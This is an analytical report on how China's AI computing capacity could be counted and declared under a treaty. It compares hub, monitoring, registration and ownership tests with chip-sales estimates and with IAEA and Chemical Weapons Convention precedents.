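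Huawei is hard to classify. It is formally private because a trade-union committee holds almost all its shares on behalf of employees, but some foreign critics argue that a Chinese trade union is in effect a state body. A treaty would need to name Huawei or include a rule for companies like it.

There seems to be no national total for the computing capacity of local governments or research institutes. Local governments publish figures for individual projects, such as the 6.6 EFLOPS that Longgang district has placed in Gui'an. The state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory has Cloud Brain II, a machine of about 1 EFLOPS that dates from 2020.

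The spending figures lend some support to the NDRC's claim, which Zhang reported in June 2026, that market forces will play the decisive role in building the network. Companies like Tencent are investing their own money for commercial reasons. But the Communist Party has promised the market a "decisive role" in allocating resources since 2013, and there has still been a great deal of state direction. Planners still steer large sites towards the hubs and help arrange their energy quotas. At the same news conference, the NDRC also promised stronger monitoring of computing resources, according to 中国证券报.

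The claim is about how companies make decisions, not who owns the results. China Mobile sells computing to paying customers and answers to shareholders in Hong Kong, so it is part of both the market and the state. If the three operators outbid everyone else for chips, market forces could produce a mostly state-owned network.

### The missing public–private split

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to divide the world's AI compute by type of owner. It uses public data on about 500 large AI systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It classes a system as private if a company owns it, public if a government body or university does, and mixed if ownership is joint or if a private project got more than 25 per cent of its funding from a government. By March 2025 private systems had about 80 per cent of the computing performance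 in the dataset and public ones about 15 per cent.

Applying the 80 per cent figure to China would be a mistake because it mainly reflects American companies. American systems make up about three-quarters of the dataset's performance, and Chinese systems only 15 per cent. The paper's categories also don't suit China. Under its definition, China Mobile's systems would be private because China Mobile is a company, even though the state controls it.

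Coverage is another problem, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured between 10 and 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The Chinese systems in their data had about 190 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision in March 2025, a quarter of the official Chinese total of 748 EFLOPS for that month. The researchers think they found government systems much more often than company ones, so a Chinese split based on even this large a sample would probably overstate the share of governments and universities. It would also count state-owned companies as private.

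Epoch AI, where some of the paper's authors worked, has since published estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. Its *AI Chip Owners* lists several large American companies separately, but not Chinese ones. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips, and all the Nvidia chips that buyers in mainland China obtained officially, to "Chinese customers" as a group.

Smuggled chips make it even harder to split China's compute by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that buyers in mainland China obtained Nvidia chips equivalent to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s in breach of American export controls in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate for official purchases since 2022 is 400,000. Nobody has published a reliable account of which companies or state bodies have the smuggled chips, and the owners have little reason to disclose them.

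The published figures don't support a reliable national split between state and private compute, or even a range. China Mobile's total can't serve as a minimum for state-owned chips because an unknown part of it is rented. Chinese officials may be able to estimate the split more accurately, since MIIT's inspection records include ownership type, but they haven't published a breakdown.

### "Any state funds"

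In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two sources, that the Chinese government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

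"Any state funds" is a very low threshold. Suppose a private company spends 1 billion yuan on a data centre. A local grant of 10 million yuan, 1 per cent of the cost, would bring the site under the guidance, but Pilz and colleagues would still class it as private. A grant of 300 million yuan would move it into their mixed category, though the company could own the whole site in either case.

The rule could therefore cover much of the industry. Reuters found from government tenders that AI data-centre projects in China had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and reported that most Chinese data centres had received some state help with construction. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus cost $8.4 billion for the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. At that rate, $100 billion would buy about 1,450 EFLOPS, close to the official national total for the end of 2025. Much of the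 money must have gone on older chips, or on projects that never got as far as buying chips, so the figure only indicates the scale. It suggests that a funding test would cover far more compute than a test of majority state ownership.

The report did not define state funds. A cash grant clearly counts, and cheap land, a tax break, discounted electricity or a loan from a state bank might too. If all of these counted, few large data centres would be outside the rule.

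There is little evidence of how officials applied the guidance. The sources didn't name the regulators that issued it or know whether it covered the whole country. One source described a project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips but stopped before construction began. A private technology company was developing the project with some state funding, so officials seem to have treated a private project as state-funded in at least that case.

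Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force. This is weak confirmation, because the entry dates from the day of the Reuters story and describes the ban as "reported". The guidance fits a wider pattern, though. PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia* mentions an August 2025 instruction that data centres should get at least half their chips from Chinese makers.

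Some large sites still seem to have foreign chips. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for the Huawei campus in Wuhu includes about 83,600 Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The campus may have had no state funding, or it may have been far enough along for regulators to make an exception, so this doesn't show that officials ignored the guidance.

If the Reuters account is right, the guidance is also good evidence that the NDRC's claim about market forces is not literally true. The developer in the north-west had chosen Nvidia chips, and the state overruled that choice because of a subsidy.

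A funding test is hard to apply in a declaration because the state may fund a building but not the chips later installed in it. For example, a city might subsidise a building in 2022, and a tenant might install its own chips there in 2026. The treaty would have to specify whether the earlier subsidy makes those chips state-funded, and for how long.

### Envision's campus at Ulanqab

Envision, a private Chinese company best known for wind turbines, opened an AI data centre in Ulanqab in August 2026. It is in the Inner Mongolia hub, so it counts under the location test. Envision (2026) says the campus can grow to more than 2 gigawatts and is designed to provide 1,000 EFLOPS with up to a million AI chips, but doesn't give the precision. If the figure is for FP16, the finished campus's capacity would equal nearly half of MIIT's national total for June 2026.

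So far the campus has about a twentieth of that. Epoch AI estimates that it became operational on 1 November with the equivalent of 48,000 H100s, or about 48 EFLOPS at FP16. Global Times had reported, in an article about the national network, that the campus officially entered operation in August. The landlord may have been counting from when the building was finished and Epoch AI from when the machines were working, and a declaration would need to choose between those dates.

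Envision seems to be mainly a landlord. According to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026), the first phase of 120 megawatts has already gone to two unnamed Chinese technology giants. Judging by the project's budget, they may also own the chips. Data Center Map lists 900 million yuan of Envision's own money and a bank loan. Its units are inconsistent, but the parts add up if the loan is 2.1 billion yuan and the total 3 billion, or about $450 million. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the operational part alone at $4.5 billion, ten times as much. One would expect a gap of about that size if Envision paid for the building and its tenants paid for the chips, but the listing is too unreliable to settle it.

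On this evidence, a test of state ownership would probably exclude the campus. Its landlord is private, and the tenants may well be too. The state owns the land if it is urban, and a state bank may have made the loan, but a definition that included the campus for either reason would include almost any large data centre in China. If one of the tenants is a state telecom operator, its chips would count but the other tenant's would not, even though both sets share a building and a power supply.

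## How much compute falls inside and outside under each definition

The choice of definition changes the total by about 48 EFLOPS for Envision's campus and can change it by more than 1,000 EFLOPS for the whole country. At the end of 2025, the hubs had 1,388 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, while the NDA's platform could schedule only 110 EFLOPS.

In the table below, "outside" is the national total minus the amount inside. The national total is 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 1.882 Million PFlops* (Song, 2026) gives the exact March figure. An empty cell means there is no published national figure.

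| Date | Definition | Inside (EFLOPS) | Outside (EFLOPS) | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | In a hub | 1,388 | 202 | Official figure | Exact, but coverage unexplained |
| End of 2025 | In a cluster | | | | |
| End of 2025 | Monitored | | | | |
| End of 2025 | Listed with MIIT | 117 | 1,473 | 中国信通院 | May include ordinary servers |
| End of 2025 | Schedulable | 110 | 1,480 | Global Times, from the NDA | Precision not stated |
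| End of 2025 | Registered | | | | |
| End of 2025 | State-owned | | | | |
| March 2026 | In a hub | over 1,506 | under 376 | CGTN | Calculated from "more than 80%" |
| March 2026 | In a cluster | | | | |
| March 2026 | Monitored | 1,370 | 512 | CGTN | Exact, at FP16 |
| March 2026 | Listed with MIIT | | | | |
| March 2026 | Schedulable | | | | |
| March 2026 | Registered | | | | |
| March 2026 | State-owned | | | | |

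The March figure for the hubs is a minimum, so it isn't evidence that their share fell.

The registration rows are empty for a different reason from the others. If officials add up the national total from their own registers, everything in that total is registered by definition, and the unregistered compute would be whatever the total missed.

### Capacity that is both in a hub and monitored

Chinese officials don't publish how much of the hubs' capacity the national platform monitors, but the March figures imply that it was between 994 and 1,370 EFLOPS. The hubs had at least 1,506 EFLOPS and the platform monitored 1,370, for a sum of at least 2,876. That is at least 994 more than the whole country had, so at least 994 EFLOPS must have been counted in both figures. The overlap can't be larger than the 1,370 EFLOPS that the platform monitored.

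The other amounts follow by subtraction. If all the compute the platform monitored was in the hubs, the 512 EFLOPS it didn't monitor consisted of 136 in the hubs and all 376 outside them. If the platform instead monitored everything outside the hubs, all 512 unmonitored EFLOPS were in the hubs.

The second column repeats the calculation with the 87 per cent hub share from the end of 2025. The third uses the July 2026 figures that 高 and 向 reported, which combine the hubs with the three areas for coordinating computing and electricity.

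| EFLOPS | March 2026, hub share 80% | March 2026, hub share 87% | July 2026, hubs and three areas 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 1,882 | 1,882 | 2,450 |
| In the designated areas | 1,506 | 1,637 | 2,083 |
| Monitored | 1,370 | 1,370 | 1,450 |
| Both | 994 to 1,370 | 1,125 to 1,370 | 1,083 to 1,450 |
| In the areas but unmonitored | 136 to 512 | 267 to 512 | 633 to 1,000 |
| Monitored but elsewhere | 0 to 376 | 0 to 245 | 0 to 367 |
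| Neither | 0 to 376 | 0 to 245 | 0 to 367 |

The platform monitors some capacity in regions without a hub, which rules out one end of each range. If that capacity was 100 EFLOPS in March and the hub share was 80 per cent, 1,270 EFLOPS would be both in a hub and monitored, 236 would be in a hub but unmonitored, and 276 would be neither in a hub nor monitored.

If the platform monitored the same share of capacity inside and outside the hubs, about 1,100 EFLOPS would be both in the hubs and monitored, and about 100 would be neither. The platform covers all ten clusters but only some regions without a hub, so it probably monitors a larger share inside the hubs. A rough guess therefore narrows the overlap to between 1,100 and 1,370 EFLOPS, and the capacity that is neither to between 100 and 376.

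The same fact weakly suggests an upper limit for the missing cluster figure. If the platform monitored every machine in the ten clusters, the clusters together had less than 1,370 EFLOPS in March. But the platform may "cover" a cluster even if only some of its data centres report.

The July column raises a greater concern about using monitoring as the test, because at least 633 EFLOPS, a quarter of the national total, was in places the state had chosen for computing but wasn't reported to the NDA's platform.

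Even the smaller amounts matter for AI. According to 中国信通院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), training a large foundation model requires a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips. The 376 EFLOPS that might be neither in a hub nor monitored would be enough for 38 clusters of 10,000 H100s.

### What the official total may leave out

All these ranges assume that the national total is complete. The two official counts for June 2026, MIIT's 2,185 EFLOPS and the National Institute of Data Development's 2,400 EFLOPS, differ by about a tenth, probably because one includes facilities that the other leaves out. Numerical precision probably doesn't explain the gap, since MIIT's figure is at FP16, according to Science and Technology Daily's *我国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (2026), and so is the NDA's total for July.

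Both counts may miss server rooms below MIIT's survey threshold, classified sites, and chips that owners choose not to report. Better coverage could therefore raise the total even if no one installed new chips. If MIIT bases its national total on its monitoring platform, which only recently reached all 31 mainland provinces, some of the past year's reported growth may be older machines counted for the first time.

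The forecast by International Data Corporation and Inspur gives a partial check. The official figure for 2025 was 16 per cent above the level it implies. For 2026 the two firms projected 2,576.5, but the official count had already reached 2,592 by the end of September. If it grows as much in the last quarter as it did in the third, it will end the year at about 3,000, again 16 per cent above the projection. A steady gap would suggest that the two series grow at about the same rate but differ in what they cover.

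### Estimates from chip sales

Outside researchers can count the chips that have reached China instead of using the registers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counted chips from four sources in H100-equivalents. This unit expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of an H100's.

ChinaTalk compares chips at 8-bit precision, but its figures for the main chips are simple to convert to FP16. Nvidia's H20, for example, has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed at either precision. One H100-equivalent is therefore about 990 trillion operations per second at FP16, so the official total of 1,590 EFLOPS is about 1.61 million H100-equivalents.

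| Source of the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | EFLOPS at FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 455 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 447 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 895 |
| All chips in China | 1,816,000 | | about 1,800 |
| Machines abroad that Chinese users can reach | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 1,016 |

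ChinaTalk's headline figure is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 2,770 EFLOPS, but over a third of that is in other countries, mostly in south-east Asia. About 1,800 EFLOPS is in China, which is 13 per cent more than the official total of 1,590. Comparing the full 2,770 with the official total would make it look as if China had hidden almost 1,200 EFLOPS.

The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence. The total would be about 1,140 EFLOPS if the estimates for all three kinds of chips in China were at the bottom of their ranges, and almost 3,000 if they were all at the top. ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and some sold chips may still be in warehouses. Either could account for a gap of 200 EFLOPS. A second ChinaTalk estimate, calculated from the compute that Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million, but it can't show how much of that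 was in China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The researchers combined an estimate based on cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with another based on the Chinese resale market. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assumed that journalists and prosecutors had found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

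Trade records give some support to a figure of this size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* mentions data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. In the largest American case, which involved employees of the server maker Supermicro, $2.5 billion of servers contained the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s. At that price, $3 billion would buy the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s. Some of the chips smuggled through Malaysia may be ones the researchers already found in court cases and press reports, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

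Epoch AI's comparisons imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories. The smuggled chips bring the total to about 1.86 million, or 1,840 EFLOPS. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI's chip ownership data includes Huawei but no other Chinese maker. ChinaTalk attributes about 204,000 H100-equivalents to the other makers, led by Alibaba's chip business. Including these would raise the total to about 2,040 EFLOPS, 28 per cent above the official figure.

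The two estimates aren't fully independent, since ChinaTalk takes much of its sales data from Epoch AI. They still make it unlikely that the official total is several times too high or too low. But the total could still miss a few hundred EFLOPS, or more than a thousand if smuggling reached 1.6 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch AI's range.

These figures are also weak evidence that the official total includes some smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1,350 EFLOPS, less than the official 1,590. But the high ends of those estimates add up to about 1,650, so the official total could be reached without smuggled chips.

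MLex's *China urges breakthroughs in AI chip, computing power as government sharpens policy* (2026) reports that an MIIT vice-minister gave the 1,590 EFLOPS as the size of China's "domestic AI chip rollout". "Domestic" more likely means that the chips are in China than that they are Chinese-made. Counting only Chinese-made chips would exclude all the Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-made chips is far below the official total, at about 895 EFLOPS and at most about 1,090.

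Every test that depends on Chinese territory excludes the machines abroad. ChinaTalk's claim that network delays make them unsuitable for large training runs from China seems doubtful. Training needs fast links between the chips, but the chips can all be in one building in Malaysia, and the developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and data.

Chinese claims about world shares use yet another measure. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21 per cent of global computing capacity, according to Global Times, but his figure probably includes ordinary computing. By comparison, 1.61 million H100-equivalents is only about 8 per cent of the 20 million that ChinaTalk cites as the world's AI chips, and about 11 per cent of the 15 million in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

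### Known clusters and electricity

Adding up estimates for individual sites gives a much smaller total than the official one. Epoch AI's estimates for the VNET and Envision campuses in Ulanqab and the Huawei campuses in Horinger and Wuhu sum to about 305,000 H100-equivalents, or 300 EFLOPS, which is 12 per cent of the official total for September 2026. All four campuses are in hubs.

The official list of large sites is longer, with 52 centres that each had more than 10,000 AI chips by the end of September, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. At exactly 10,000 chips each, they would have 160 EFLOPS with A100s or 515 with H100s, which is between 6 and 20 per cent of the national total. Either many of these centres are far larger than the minimum or most of China's compute is in smaller ones. An inspector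 would want to know which, because 52 large sites are much easier to visit than thousands of small ones.

National electricity use is too rough a check to settle the matter. People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) reports that China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 19 gigawatts. The official AI total of 1,590 EFLOPS would draw about 2 gigawatts at full power on H100s, or 3 on Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. Cooling and other overheads would bring this to between 2.7 and 4 gigawatts. That fits easily within the 19 gigawatts, but so would an extra 250 EFLOPS, which would use only another 2 to 3 per cent of it.

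### How the same machines give different totals

These estimates can be compared only if they use the same numerical precision and the same kind of rating. The table shows how the end-2025 total would change if officials counted the same machines using a different measure.

| Measure | EFLOPS |
|---|---|
| Rated speed at FP16 | 1,590 |
| Rated speed at 8-bit precision | about 3,180 |
| FP16 with Nvidia's "sparse" rating, if every chip had one | about 3,180 |
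| Rated speed at FP32, if every chip were an H100 | about 108 |
| 40 per cent of rated FP16 speed | 636 |

The sparse rating assumes that a chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero, but most training runs can't do this. Epoch AI uses the ordinary "dense" rating. If companies mistakenly used 8-bit speeds for just a tenth of China's true capacity, the national total would still be 10 per cent too high.

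The 40 per cent figure is plausible for a large training run, but actual performance depends heavily on the operator. An expert at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology quoted by 聯合新聞網 said that centres with the same hardware could differ considerably in useful output, partly because of how they divide up a job, how often the network clogs and how quickly they recover from faults. The academy's 2025 report also found large differences in use, and singled out centres built by local governments and state investment companies as needing improvement. Rated speed may therefore exaggerate the useful output of state-owned compute more than that of private compute.

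MIIT also publishes a national utilisation rate for computing facilities. Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* gave it as 71.4 per cent, alongside the June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS. The product of the two, 1,560 EFLOPS, is probably not the amount of compute in use, because the rate may well be the share of racks that contain equipment. Empty racks have no chips, so the total should already exclude them. But if some operators reported the full design capacity of half-empty buildings, the installed total would be lower than the official one.

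China Mobile's AI centre in Hohhot shows how far estimates for one site can differ. *全球运营商最大单体智算中心扩容工程* (2026), a report on the centre's expansion by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives 16,700 PFLOPS (16.7 EFLOPS) of intelligent computing. It also reports about 20,000 AI cards, over 85 per cent of them Chinese-made, and 120 megawatts of power for equipment in the two new buildings.

The 20,000 cards would provide about 15.6 EFLOPS at FP16 if they were all Huawei's 910C, or about 6.7 if they were all the older 910B. An estimate based only on the power supply, assuming that CloudMatrix systems filled both buildings, would be 64 EFLOPS. The official figure is possible if nearly all the cards are recent models, but it may also include chips for the new buildings that were not in the count of 20,000.

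The site's total of 20,100 PFLOPS is also odd, because it leaves 3,400 PFLOPS for computing other than AI. By the official glossary's conversion, that is equivalent to 1.7 million ordinary server processors, which would need far more than 120 megawatts. The operator may have combined figures measured at different numerical precisions, or counted some machines that have AI chips as non-AI computing.

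Counting sites still under construction can inflate a total by much more. A centre being built in Qingyang, in the Gansu hub, is to have more than 8,800 racks and 108 EFLOPS (孙, 2026), equal to 5 per cent of MIIT's national total for June. Counting it before the chips arrive would roughly triple the Qingyang cluster's total, which was about 50 EFLOPS in the summer of 2025.

### Double counting

Adding up the platforms would count many machines more than once. The NDA's platform monitored 1,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026, and 聯合新聞網 put MIIT's interconnection system at 362 EFLOPS by the end of September. The Supercomputing Internet would add about 250 EFLOPS if all its GPU cards were as fast as H100s. Together these come to about 2,062 EFLOPS. If the NDA's platform already monitors everything in the other two systems, the correct total is 1,450 EFLOPS and the sum is about 612 EFLOPS too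 high.

At least one large site is probably included in two of these figures. The Zhengzhou node is part of the Supercomputing Internet and, according to its builder, is also connected to the national scheduling system, so 31 to 99 EFLOPS could be included in both.

Regional totals have the same problem. Chongqing plans to add 20 EFLOPS to its schedulable computing in 2026. If all of that came from machines in Xinjiang, the two regions' targets would add up to 110 EFLOPS for machines that provide 90. Company totals can overlap too, as with the capacity that China Mobile rents. Listing each chip once, by serial number and location, would avoid this double counting.

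### Four cases under the four tests

The last case in this table is hypothetical. A private company in a province without a hub has 10,000 H100s, or about 10 EFLOPS, and uses them only to train its own models. The cluster isn't connected to any platform.

| | Zhengzhou node | Envision's campus at Ulanqab | Machines in Hami for Chongqing | Private unconnected cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (EFLOPS) | 31 to 99 | about 48 so far | | about 10 |
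| Located in a hub | No | Yes | No | No |
| Connected to a platform | Yes | Unclear | Yes, once Chongqing can schedule them | No |
| Registered | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly, once built | Yes, if it follows the rules |
| Owned by the state | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | No |

The unclear answers have different causes. The science ministry started the Supercomputing Internet, but that doesn't mean it owns the chips in Zhengzhou. At Ulanqab, it is unclear whether Envision's unnamed tenants report to the NDA's platform. In Hami, ownership depends on which companies buy the machines, and a treaty would also have to specify whether a connection to Chongqing's own platform is enough.

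Registration is the only test likely to include all four. The private cluster's servers would draw about 12.5 megawatts, which counts as 5,000 standard racks. That is far above the thresholds for MIIT's survey and an energy review. But a foreign government couldn't confirm this without access to the Chinese records.

Combining the hub and connection tests helps only if the treaty joins them with "or". If a site had to be in a hub *and* connected to a platform, Zhengzhou, Hami and the private training cluster would all be excluded, and whether Envision's campus counted would depend on its tenants. Nationally, the "and" rule would have covered between 994 and 1,370 EFLOPS in March 2026, assuming that monitoring counts as connection and that the hub share is 80 per cent. The "or" rule would have covered between 1,506 and 1,882 EFLOPS, but it would still have excluded the private training cluster.

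## How treaties and AI proposals draw the boundary of a declaration

Both the hub test and the connection test can miss a private training cluster because Chinese officials created hubs and platforms to steer construction and share machines, not to inform other governments. Negotiators of nuclear and chemical treaties faced a similar problem with reactors and factories. China's own nuclear agreement is based on a list that China draws up. Most other agreements define what a state must declare and leave the state to identify what meets the definition.

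### A list that China draws up

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out nuclear safeguards to check that states don't divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, so China did not have to accept them when it volunteered in 1985. The Los Angeles Times article *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reports that China offered "some of its civilian nuclear installations" without naming any.

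The resulting agreement, INFCIRC/369, has been in force since 1989. IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), the French text, sets out the procedure:

1. China gives the IAEA a list of peaceful nuclear facilities on its territory. It can add or remove facilities as it sees fit.
2. The IAEA chooses facilities from the list and notifies China.
3. Safeguards apply to the nuclear material in the chosen facilities.
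4. China can withdraw material by notifying the IAEA, and the safeguards on that material then end.

The agreement covers only the facilities on China's list, so leaving a reactor off does not make the list incomplete. Inspectors check whether material has improperly left the chosen facilities, but they are not tasked with looking for others.

China had offered nine facilities for IAEA safeguards by 2004. Hiroshima for Peace, citing the IAEA's annual report for 2020, lists three under safeguards: a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. China had about 50 power reactors at the time. The IAEA may not have wanted to inspect many more facilities, since inspecting a state that already has nuclear weapons does little to stop their spread.

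A declaration of "the national integrated computing network" could work in much the same way. If Beijing could decide which areas were hubs or which data centres joined a platform, it could remove a campus from the declaration as easily as it can remove a reactor from the list.

The agreement also allows substitution. If another agreement requires safeguards on particular material in China, China can ask the IAEA to inspect other material of the same quantity and composition instead. Suppose the United States sold China 10,000 H200s on condition that inspectors could visit them. A similar clause would let China show the inspectors 10,000 different H200s. The swap would be harmless if the inspections were meant to count chips, but not if they were meant to keep the imported chips out of military work.

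### Territory, jurisdiction and control

States without nuclear weapons accept a much wider rule. The NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026) reprints the model for their agreements, INFCIRC/153. Under this model, a state accepts safeguards on all uranium, thorium and plutonium past the ore stage in any peaceful nuclear work "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". The IAEA described this as a shift from safeguarding particular facilities to safeguarding the full fuel cycle.

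- *Territory* depends only on location, so it covers private and foreign-owned facilities.
- *Jurisdiction* extends to places outside the territory where the state's law applies, such as a ship flying its flag.
- *Control* extends to activities that the state directs elsewhere, such as a laboratory it runs in another country.

Because the text joins the three with "or", nobody has to decide whether a company is state-owned before including its facilities. Applied to chips, the formula would cover both Apple's servers in Ulanqab and a private developer's training cluster. It would also cover chips in Hong Kong, which is Chinese territory but not one of the 31 mainland provinces connected to MIIT's platform.

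The formula works less well for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If ByteDance rents a cluster in Malaysia from a Malaysian company, the chips are on Malaysian territory, and a private company's lease would not normally put them under the Chinese state's control. The case for Chinese control would be stronger if China Mobile owned and ran the site. Most of the roughly 1,000 EFLOPS that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese users could reach abroad would therefore appear only in other states' declarations, if those states made any.

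Under INFCIRC/153, responsibility for nuclear material passes from the exporting state to the importing one no later than arrival, so a shipment should always be in one state's accounts. The exporter must notify the IAEA in advance of transfers above one "effective kilogram", and it must add up smaller shipments to the same country over three months. A similar rule for servers would stop a state from avoiding notification by sending them a few at a time.

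The effective kilogram is a weighted unit, rather like the H100-equivalent. Plutonium counts at its actual weight. Uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg enriched to 20 per cent counts as:

100 × 0.2² = 4 effective kilograms.

At 90 per cent enrichment, the same weight would count as 81. Because the formula is part of the agreement, a state can't shrink its total by choosing a different measure. Chinese computing totals lack this protection because officials can change the numerical precision used to calculate them.

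### Small amounts and military uses

States can have small amounts of nuclear material exempted from safeguards, including up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium (again weighted by enrichment). This limit applies to the whole state, whereas MIIT's survey threshold applies to each computing centre separately. The survey would therefore miss a drug company with ten small server rooms in different cities. Under a national limit, the first few rooms would use up the exemption and the state would have to declare the rest.

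INFCIRC/153 also allows some military uses of nuclear material, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. The state tells the IAEA about the activity, and safeguards don't apply while the material is used for it. The IAEA must still be told the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, but it doesn't approve the activity or receive classified information about it. A chip treaty could treat classified data centres similarly, with the state declaring the number and type of chips they held but not what they computed. Inspectors could not check that number directly, so a state could hide chips by understating it.

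The state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them. The state must send the IAEA its first report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Routine inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points". If the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection elsewhere, but it must first consult the state and get its agreement to the access. If they disagree, the IAEA's governing board can call on the state to act. For similar accounts of chips, China's existing registers would be the obvious starting point.

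### What Iraq left out

Iraq showed the weakness of this arrangement. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, yet it built a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work took place in buildings they did not inspect at Tuwaitha, a site they already visited. The boundary was wide enough to include the programme, but the inspectors lacked the information and access to find it.

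Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, date the groundwork for a remedy to 1991–1996. The resulting Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, widened what states report beyond the nuclear material itself. According to the text in the NPT Briefing Book, they must also declare:

- every building on a nuclear site, with its use, its contents if these aren't obvious, and a map;
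- the manufacture of certain equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges, and exports of listed equipment;
- fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material;
- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The equivalents for AI would be every building on a data-centre campus, chip and server factories, chip exports and planned sites. An inspector could check these against each other for inconsistencies. For example, a factory might have made 50,000 chips when its customers had declared only 40,000.

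For research, the state's duty depends on how it is connected to the work. It must declare research that it has "funded, specifically authorized or controlled", or that others do on its behalf, wherever the work takes place. For other research within the country, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only about particularly sensitive subjects such as enrichment. If a chip treaty copied this distinction, most Chinese data centres that had received a subsidy would fall under the stricter duty. A private training cluster with no state funding might fall under the weaker one, though it could matter just as much.

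The state draws the boundary of each nuclear site, but it must include facilities there that provide essential services, such as waste treatment. The IAEA can also ask about places outside the boundary that it thinks are functionally related to the site. A similar rule for AI compute would let inspectors ask about a training cluster that a cloud company had moved across the road from its declared building.

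Inspectors can visit places selectively to check for undeclared material and activities, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. They can give two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at nearby locations or by other means.

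By the end of 2025, 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, had additional protocols in force. China's took effect in March 2002, but states with nuclear weapons can choose which measures in the model protocol to accept, so China does not necessarily make the full declaration.

### Chemicals, activities and tonnes

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer political precedent, because China joined it in 1997 under the same rules for industry as every other member. States must declare any chemical weapons they have. They must also declare civilian plants, including private ones, depending on the chemical, what the plant does with it and the amount.

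| Chemicals | Yearly threshold for declaring a site |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and close precursors with few peaceful uses | Making more than 100 grams for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals |
| Schedule 2: other high-risk chemicals with limited commercial use | Making, processing or consuming more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with large commercial uses | Making more than 30 tonnes |
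| Most other organic chemicals | Making more than 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets lower declaration thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. An AI treaty could likewise set a lower threshold for the newest training chips than for older ones. Under the convention, a state must declare a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals if the plant exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years or is expected to exceed it in the next. A company therefore can't avoid declaration by stopping production just before the count.

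The Convention defines a plant site as one or more plants in the same place under one operational control, together with their shared infrastructure. Under such a rule, a company with two server rooms in one building would have to count them together.

Governments collect the declarations from companies under national law. The treaty sets which chemicals and quantities must be declared, so a government can't exclude a plant by leaving it out of a national programme. It could still fail to find a plant, or conceal one. Syria, which joined in 2013, repeatedly amended its declaration after inspectors questioned gaps in it.

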